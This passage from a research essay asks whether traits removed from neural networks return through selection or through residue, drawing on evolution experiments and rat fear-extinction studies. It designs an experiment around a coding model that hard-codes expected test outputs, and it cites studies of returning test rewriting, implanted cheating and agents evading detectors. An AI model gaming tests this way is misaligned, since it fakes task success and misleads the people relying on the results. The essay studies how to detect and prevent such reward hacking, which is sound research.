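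Yedid then looked for residue of the old trait by disabling each instruction in a program to see which ones EQU needed. In one lineage, 13 of the 18 instructions that the new version of EQU needed had survived from the old one. In another, 8 of the original 15 instructions survived, but the new version used none of them. The survival of part of an old mechanism therefore doesn't prove that it contributed to the trait's return.

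### Fear that comes back without new shocks

In psychology, extinction means something quite different. A rat that hears a tone before each electric shock learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, and psychologists call this extinction. The response can return in several ways:

- In spontaneous recovery, it returns after a delay.
- In renewal, it returns when the animal hears the tone in a different place from the one where extinction happened.
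- In reinstatement, it returns after a few shocks without the tone.
- In rapid reacquisition, new pairings of tone and shock bring it back faster than the animal first learned it, much like Ebbinghaus's savings.

After extinction, a rat's fear of the tone can return when a month passes or the rat is moved to another cage. Neither change gives the rat new information about the link between tone and shock, so extinction cannot have erased that link. Rapid reacquisition is weaker evidence, since a rat could learn faster the second time just because it is used to the procedure. Psychologists therefore came to see extinction as new learning, in which the rat learns that the tone is safe but keeps the old memory, and the two compete.

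This leaves open when an animal forms a new memory and when it changes the old one. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, propose that animals explain what they observe by latent causes, which are hidden situations such as "shocks are happening" or "all is quiet". On each trial, the animal judges which situation it is in. Before it hears or feels anything, the probability of a familiar situation is proportional to

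Σ exp(−k × time since each earlier trial in that situation) + b

and the probability of a new one to a constant, α. The exponential gives recent trials more weight, at a rate set by k, and b keeps old situations from being ruled out. The animal combines this with what it observes, then updates its expectation of a shock, V, for the situation it thinks it is in:

V ← V + η(x − V)

Here x is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the learning rate. With the paper's settings, three shocks raise V from 0.05 to 0.79. If the rat attributes 24 tones without shocks to the same situation, V falls to 0.004. If it instead infers that a new, safe situation has begun, V for the dangerous situation stays at 0.79, and the rat will fear the tone again when that situation seems likely. A day after extinction, the safe situation is more probable because it is more recent. After a month, both situations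 are long past, so this difference in recency matters less and fear returns.

The theory suggests that extinction should work better if it starts less abruptly, and Gershman and colleagues tested this on rats. After three pairings of tone and shock, each rat heard 24 tones the next day. One group received no more shocks. The "gradual" group received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so shocks became rarer. The "gradual reverse" group received shocks with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so shocks became more frequent before they stopped. No group received shocks with the last nine tones.

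In the group with no further shocks, freezing hadn't significantly increased a day later, but it had after 30 days. Fear returned least in the gradual group, both after the delay and after two reminder shocks. The gradual reverse group received the same number of shocks, so the gradual group's advantage must have come from the order of events. In the model, rats in the gradual group attribute everything to one situation, and V falls to about 0.07 by the end of extinction.

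The experiment supports the general theory better than it supports this particular model. An earlier version couldn't explain why the two gradual schedules differed, so Song and colleagues added assumptions until their simulations reproduced the pattern, including that rats settle on a single most likely account of events between sessions. Even then, the model didn't produce the overall rise in fear that the gradual reverse group showed. The advantage of gradual extinction has more support, since other researchers have replicated it in people.

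Unlike the bacteria, the rats regained the trait without renewed reward for it. None of the test tones came with a shock, and the rats tested after the 30-day delay had received no training since the earlier test. But if the latent-cause account is right, "residue" is a slightly misleading word for what remained, because the rat has kept a response for one situation, rather than failing to forget it, and is reasonably guessing that the situation may have returned.

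### Where the comparison with trained networks breaks down

A network's weights don't change while nobody is training it, so spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart. The counterpart of renewal is the return of a trait when the prompt changes, but a network can still retain a trait that doesn't return this way, as did the model that Xu, Yue and colleagues put through unlearning with gradient ascent.

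Dollo's law doesn't apply well to neural networks either. Mutations alter genes whether or not they are used, but gradient descent leaves a weight alone if changing it wouldn't affect the loss. A disused mechanism can therefore survive long further training, as Mutlu's inactive units may have done. Many optimisers also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which is closer to genetic decay. Still, a trait's long absence is weaker evidence that its residue has gone in a network than in an animal lineage.

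Ordinary training also changes a single network, while evolution works on a whole population. EQU could return in programs unrelated to those that had lost it, which was easy to see from their family trees. In a network, a newly learned route to the old behaviour has to use many of the same weights as the old route, so it is much harder to tell which route brought the behaviour back.

Supervised training also differs from evolution because its examples can push a network towards behaviour that it never produces by itself. Reinforcement learning is more like evolution, since it too depends on the trait appearing by chance. But a bacterial colony can contain a billion cells, so a mutation found in one cell in 100 million has several chances to spread, while a group of 64 sampled answers would almost never include one that rare.

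## How to design a test that separates selection from residue

The bacteria regained their flagella only because moving gave them an advantage and their flagellum genes had survived. A trait removed from a neural network can also return through both selection and residue. Researchers can measure each contribution by training copies of one model that differ in whether they ever had the trait, whether further training rewards it, or both.

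Suppose a coding model learned to hard-code during reinforcement learning, printing the expected test outputs instead of solving the problem. Its developers have trained the habit away and want to resume reinforcement learning on problems whose tests still reward it.

### The arms of the experiment

The experiment has several arms, each a set of training runs under one condition. In the table, the cleaned model is the one that acquired hard-coding and then lost it. The control model comes from the same pre-trained model but never acquired hard-coding. Every arm gets the same number of updates.

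| Arm | Starting model | Further training | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Cleaned | Original problems and reward | Nothing by itself |
| Unrelated training | Cleaned | Data that neither show nor reward hard-coding | That any further training would have revived the trait |
| Payoff cancelled | Cleaned | Original problems, with no advantage for hard-coding | That the trait would have returned without a payoff |
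| Never trained | Control | Original problems and reward | That the trait would have appeared without its history |
| Baseline | Control | Original problems, with no advantage for hard-coding | That the trait appears in any model trained on these problems |
| Graded payoff | Cleaned | Original problems, with several sizes of advantage | That a side effect of changing the reward made the difference |
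| Deeper removal | Cleaned more thoroughly | Original problems and reward | That the original removal left nothing behind |
| Fresh optimiser | Cleaned, with the optimiser reset | Original problems and reward | That the optimiser's running averages carried the trait over |

The control model should also go through the removal training, even though it has no trait to remove. Otherwise the removal data could make the two models differ, as the 500 safe answers may have done in the insecure-code experiments by He and colleagues.

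*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) shows why the never-trained arm matters. Researchers made Llama-3.2-1B unlearn facts about invented authors, retrained it on half of the authors and tested it on the other half. After unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining raised the model's ROUGE-L score from zero to 0.290. A control model that had never seen any of the authors scored 0.353 after the same retraining, so most of the rise was probably the model regaining its ability to write a sensible answer, and there is little sign of residue. The model unlearned with SimNPO, another method, shows much more sign of residue even though its score fell from 0.591 to 0.489 during retraining, because it stayed well above the control's.

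### Cancelling the payoff

Adding hidden tests would remove the reward for hard-coding, but it would also put hard-coding at a disadvantage, because hard-coded answers would fail while some honest ones passed. Training would then discourage hard-coding even if residue still favored it, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that there was no residue.

A more exact method is to give every hard-coded answer the average reward of the honest answers to the same problem. Its advantage under GRPO is then zero. This requires a reliable way to detect hard-coding, since any hard-coded answer the detector misses still earns the full reward.

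Animal researchers use another method, yoking, which keeps the rewards but breaks their connection with behaviour. In a classic experiment, one dog could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks whatever it did. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied this design to copies of Qwen3-0.6B. In each play of a game, a copy chose A or B two times, and earlier training had taught it to answer B then A. One copy of each pair had a 90% chance of a reward after that sequence and a 10% chance after any other. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its answers. Over eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the trained sequence in 99% of plays, compared with 15% for the yoked copies.

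The payoff clearly helped to maintain the sequence, but the payoff wasn't quite zero in the yoked copies. Both conditions deducted 0.2 points for starting with B, and the yoked copies learned to avoid the deduction by answering A twice in 58% of plays. Schulz included the deduction to represent the effort of pressing the panel, and dropped it from a second experiment. In a test of hard-coding, a length penalty could have the same effect if hard-coded programs were shorter than honest ones, so the researchers would have to cancel that difference too.

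Rewards can also be random, but random rewards aren't necessarily neutral. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that rewards drawn independently of the answers carry no information about which answers are correct. They then used such rewards to train OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on synthetic arithmetic problems. In eight runs from one checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through its training), accuracy rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 percentage points, and four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

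Researchers disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews explanations that include test questions in the training data, a bias in how the training method limits its updates, and faults in the evaluation. Whatever the cause, a trait can rise in the payoff-cancelled arm for reasons unrelated to its removal. The test therefore needs the baseline arm, which gives the control model the same training with the same cancelled payoff.

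### Varying the payoff, the removal and the optimiser

Any change to the reward may have side effects, such as making rewards scarcer and slowing all learning. Testing several sizes of payoff makes a side effect easier to recognise. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents that could solve a task or press a button that relieved their simulated needs directly. It tested four penalties for pressing the button, with 20 agents at each. One agent solved the task at a penalty of zero, three at 0.01, and all 20 at both 0.1 and 1. This suggests that pressing stopped being worthwhile at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. The counterpart for a removed trait is Wu and Tang's limit on rewarded correct answers, which changed how soon test rewriting returned.

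In the deeper-removal arm, the researchers might distil the cleaned model into a randomly initialised network, as in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. If the trait then returns more slowly, they also need to check that the new model hasn't become a slower learner in general. Schulz's main finding shows that earlier training can change how fast a model learns something else. After the button game, both copies in each pair learned a new task with a fresh optimiser. The copies whose earlier rewards had depended on their answers improved faster, by an average of 4 points. In the second experiment, where both copies had trained on identical answers, the difference was 8.7 points. Researchers should therefore teach the deeply cleaned model and the original cleaned model an unrelated habit and compare how fast they learn it.

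Resetting the optimiser clears the kind of trace that Xu found in its running averages. In one of Xu's runs, 24 steps after the owl signal entered, about 90% of the signal's calculated contribution was in the average of recent gradients. But a reset can change later training even when there is no trace of the trait. In one test with SmolLM2 in *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026), a training step with the stored momentum damaged performance on an old task, while a step of the same size after a reset improved it. In a test with the Adam optimiser, keeping the history gave a better result than resetting it.

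*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) addresses this problem by combining weights from two training runs, then continuing training with fresh values for the optimiser's running averages, those of one parent run, or those of the other. In the hard-coding experiment, the cleaned model could likewise continue training with its own averages, fresh ones or the control model's. If hard-coding returns at the same rate in all three cases, the optimiser probably isn't responsible, though residue may still be present in the weights. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026), differences between training histories appeared during 500 further updates even after the researchers had replaced or removed the optimiser's history.

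### A two-by-two example

Comparing the main, payoff-cancelled, never-trained and baseline arms shows how selection and residue combine. In this example with invented figures, the models hard-code the following shares of their answers after equal training.

| Starting model | Payoff cancelled | Payoff present |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2% | 10% |
| Cleaned | 15% | 40% |

In the control model, the payoff adds 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. This model never had the habit, so the 8 points are evidence that the objective selects for hard-coding. The developers should expect a new model to pick up the habit if they train it the same way, however thoroughly they remove it from the old one.

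With the payoff cancelled, the cleaned model's hard-coding rate is 13 points higher than the control's (15 versus 2). The reward doesn't favour hard-coding in either arm, and both models have the same pre-training, so the difference is evidence of residue. A more thorough removal should reduce the difference.

If the two effects simply added up, the cleaned model would reach 2 + 8 + 13 = 23% with the payoff present. It reaches 40%, and the other 17 points are the interaction:

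(40 − 15) − (10 − 2) = 17

These 17 points appear only when residue and payoff are both present, so crediting them to either one alone would be a mistake. They still matter for deciding what to fix, because either fix eliminates them. Cancelling the payoff lowers the rate by 25 points, from 40% to 15%, while a removal that left no residue would lower it by 30, from 40% to 10%. These reductions add up to 55 points, although the rate is only 38 points above the baseline, because both include the same 17 points.

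The interaction is positive in percentage points but negative in log-odds, so it doesn't show that residue made hard-coding more rewarding. In the log-odds model, a constant payoff produces a larger rise in percentage points from 15% than from 2%. Here the payoff raises the log-odds by 1.69 in the control model and by 1.33 in the cleaned one. If it had raised them by 1.69 in both, the cleaned model would have reached 49%. Researchers should choose the scale before the experiment and report all four rates so that readers can calculate the interaction on both scales.

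Small experiments estimate interactions poorly, because the random errors of all four arms add to the error of the estimate. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 6 points between runs (again invented), the standard error would be 3.8 points for the payoff effect and 5.4 for the interaction. The 8-point payoff effect would be only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence from so few runs. Halving the standard errors would require four times as many runs.

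Mao and colleagues' experiments contain a real two-by-two comparison, though they studied the learning of arithmetic and not the return of something removed. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 500 steps of reinforcement learning:

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Random rewards | Rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pre-training | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| End of pre-training | +4.3 | +79.5 |

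The later checkpoint started at only 2.5% accuracy, but rewarding correct answers raised its score by about 75 points more than random rewards did. The choice of reward made no difference to the early checkpoint. Nearly all of the effect is therefore an interaction between the reward and what the model had already learned. Someone who tested only the early checkpoint might conclude that the reward hardly selects for correct arithmetic.

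Mao and colleagues also separated how often a model produces good answers from how much it learns from them. They took the last checkpoint of pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens later, after training on more selective data. They then trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On answers the earlier checkpoint had written, the later one gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. On answers the later checkpoint had written, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. The results varied a lot between runs, but differences in what the checkpoints sample can't explain the gap. Training the cleaned and control models on the same stored examples of hard-coding would show whether residue affects how much a model learns from them, as well as how often it hard-codes at the start.

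### The objection that selection acts on what is there

One could object that selection and residue can't be separated even in principle. Training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and how much reward a trait earns depends on how well the model carries it out and on what else the model can do. All of this depends on the model's history. On this view, the 8 points in the invented example don't measure a property of the objective, because they also depend on the control model's weights.

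*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objection some support. The researchers studied small models that had to represent four features in two dimensions, so the features overlapped and interfered. Which features overlapped depended on the behaviour that had produced the earlier data. When 40% of that data came from behaviour E, E then earned 0.496 less than its alternative, S, but when 60% did, E earned 1.496 more. The researchers had matched how often each feature occurred, so the earlier data seems to have changed which behaviour earned more by changing how the model represented its inputs.

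The objection is right that a payoff advantage depends on both the objective and the model, so the 17-point interaction can't be divided into a share for selection and a share for residue. But the two-by-two design can still measure what happens when researchers change either the reward or the starting model while keeping the other fixed, which is possible because the reward function is separate from the weights. Similarly, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the bacteria's swimming came from the surviving genes, but biologists can still find out what happens without those genes or without the need to move.

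The objection does limit how far the results generalise. The 8 points apply to one control model, and a stronger model that solves most problems honestly might gain nothing from hard-coding. Repeating the two-by-two comparison with models of different ability would show how much the payoff effect varies. If the effect changed sign, anyone claiming that the objective selects for hard-coding would have to specify in which models it does.

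### Testing whether the objective requires the trait

Even a large payoff effect in the control model shows only that the objective favours the trait. To test for a requirement, researchers have to look for a model that scores just as well without it. The Rashomon set, as defined in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), gives a precise meaning to "just as well":

R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε}

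The test covers the models under consideration whose expected loss is at most ε higher than a reference model's. If the reference is the best model available and ε is very small, the trait is required when every model in this set has it. A single model in the set without the trait is enough to show that it isn't required.

To find such a model, researchers can train from several starting points with penalties of different sizes for the trait. They should also keep the ordinary reward. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero with every random seed, because the agent could avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful. The researchers should then score each model on the original objective, without the penalty, and check whether its score is within ε of the best model that has the trait. They should also test for the trait with a different detector from the one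 that set the penalty, in case the model has only learned to evade the first one.

The final step is to lift the penalty and continue training. In the earlier example, a model can guess, follow a hint or solve the question, for average rewards of 0.25, 0.8 and 1. Under the replicator equation, hint-following temporarily rose to 47% of answers. A penalty of 0.6 reduces its reward to 0.2, less than the reward for guessing. After 20 steps with the penalty, the model solves more than 99.9% of questions. If the researchers then lift the penalty, hint-following does not return, because its reward of 0.8 is lower than the reward for solving. If they lift it after only five steps, hint-following rises to about 4% before it disappears.

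When a trait comes back after the penalty ends, the score helps to show why. If the score rises along with the trait, the trait-free model had probably not reached the best score, and the search should continue. If the score stays the same, the trait isn't required, and something other than a better score is bringing it back, such as residue or a preference for familiar solutions. Leavitt and Morcos's penalty on class selectivity was the first half of such a test.

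Failing to find a trait-free model is weaker evidence than finding one. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the full Rashomon set from the empirical one, which contains only the good models that particular training procedures reached. A trait could appear in every model of the empirical set because the procedures share a bias. Researchers can test the search on a similar task for which they have already built a good trait-free model. If the search fails there too, its failure on the real task is weak evidence that the trait is required.

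### Practical difficulties

A control model that has never had a common trait is hard to find. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, for example, followed some planted hints before He and colleagues implanted any cheating. A two-by-two comparison with these models as controls would measure the residue of the implanted habit, but not residue from pre-training. Filtering the trait out of the pre-training data would give a cleaner control, though usually only for a small model. Researchers could also implant a version of the trait that would almost never appear in ordinary text, such as following a newly invented symbol.

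A rewarded trait can't return if the model never produces it. Each of Wu and Tang's runs sampled 51,200 answers. A trait that starts at one in a million has about a 5% chance of appearing even once in a run of that size, unless other changes in the model make it more common. Researchers should count how often the trait appears during training, not just in the final test. If it is too rare, they could insert the same small number of trait examples into the training samples of every arm, including the baseline, because the examples themselves demonstrate the trait. The reward in each arm would then determine whether those examples spread.

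The further training also has to be able to revive the trait. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tried five optimiser settings for retraining unlearned models, and three failed to provide a useful test. Plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing after any unlearning method, while Adafactor ruined the models' general performance. Researchers who used only plain gradient descent could have concluded that every removal was permanent. To guard against this, they can include a model in which they know the trait is merely hidden, like the half-frozen network that Deeb and Roger used. If the training doesn't revive the trait there, its absence in the main arm is uninformative.

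The timing of the measurements can decide the result. In Schulz's first experiment, both copies in each pair were close to the maximum score after 16 updates, so testing only at the end would not have shown the difference in learning speed. For the second experiment, Schulz chose a window of one to eight updates before generating any of the training data. Someone who stopped Wu and Tang's runs at step 20 would have missed the return of test rewriting. Researchers who choose the stopping point after seeing the curves can make a trait look absent or dominant, so they should choose it beforehand or report the whole curve.

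Researchers should also choose the measure and the number of runs beforehand. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the planned measure was button presses per episode. When the price rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the median episode shrank from 627 steps to 35, so presses per episode would have fallen about eighteenfold even if the agents had kept pressing at the same rate. The median number of presses per step fell only about fourfold. The choice between the average and the best run matters just as much. At the end of pre-training, Mao and colleagues' random rewards produced an average gain of 4.3 points. One checkpoint later the average gain was 26.8 points, but it came mainly from half of the runs. If researchers stop adding runs as soon as the trait returns once, unreliable effects like this will look much more consistent than they are.

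If two arms must perform equally before they are compared, researchers also need a rule for deciding when they do. Mutlu always used the earliest checkpoint at which a pair of networks met the accuracy criteria, and counted the pair as unmatched if no checkpoint did. Under this rule, Mutlu could not pick the checkpoint with the most interesting difference.

### What each pattern of results supports

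In this table, a rate is high if it exceeds the baseline arm's rate by a margin that the researchers chose in advance.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| High in the main and never-trained arms, low with the payoff cancelled | The objective selects for the trait, so a better removal would probably only delay its return |
| High in the main and payoff-cancelled arms, low in the never-trained arm | Residue brings the trait back, so a better removal should help |
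| High only in the main arm | The return depends on residue and payoff together, and fixing either should prevent most of it |
| High in the main, payoff-cancelled and never-trained arms | Residue and payoff can each produce the trait, so both need fixing |
| High only in the never-trained arm | The objective selects for the trait, but the removal still protects the cleaned model |
| Similar in the main and baseline arms, with the trait common in both | Familiarity from pre-training or a general effect of the further training may explain the trait |
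| Rare in all four arms | No conclusion, unless the trait appeared in the samples and the training revived a trait known to be hidden |
| The return grows steadily with the payoff | Stronger evidence of selection |
| The cleaned model regains the trait on unrelated data, and the control doesn't acquire it | Residue that other training can reactivate |
| The return is weaker after deeper removal, and the model learns other habits at normal speed | Residue in the weights |
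| The return disappears with fresh running averages and with the control model's | Residue in the optimiser |
| A trait-free model scores within ε of the best and stays trait-free after the penalty ends | The objective doesn't require the trait |
| Every trait-free model scores worse, though the same search succeeds on a task with a known trait-free solution | The objective probably requires the trait, at least for the models and training methods tried |
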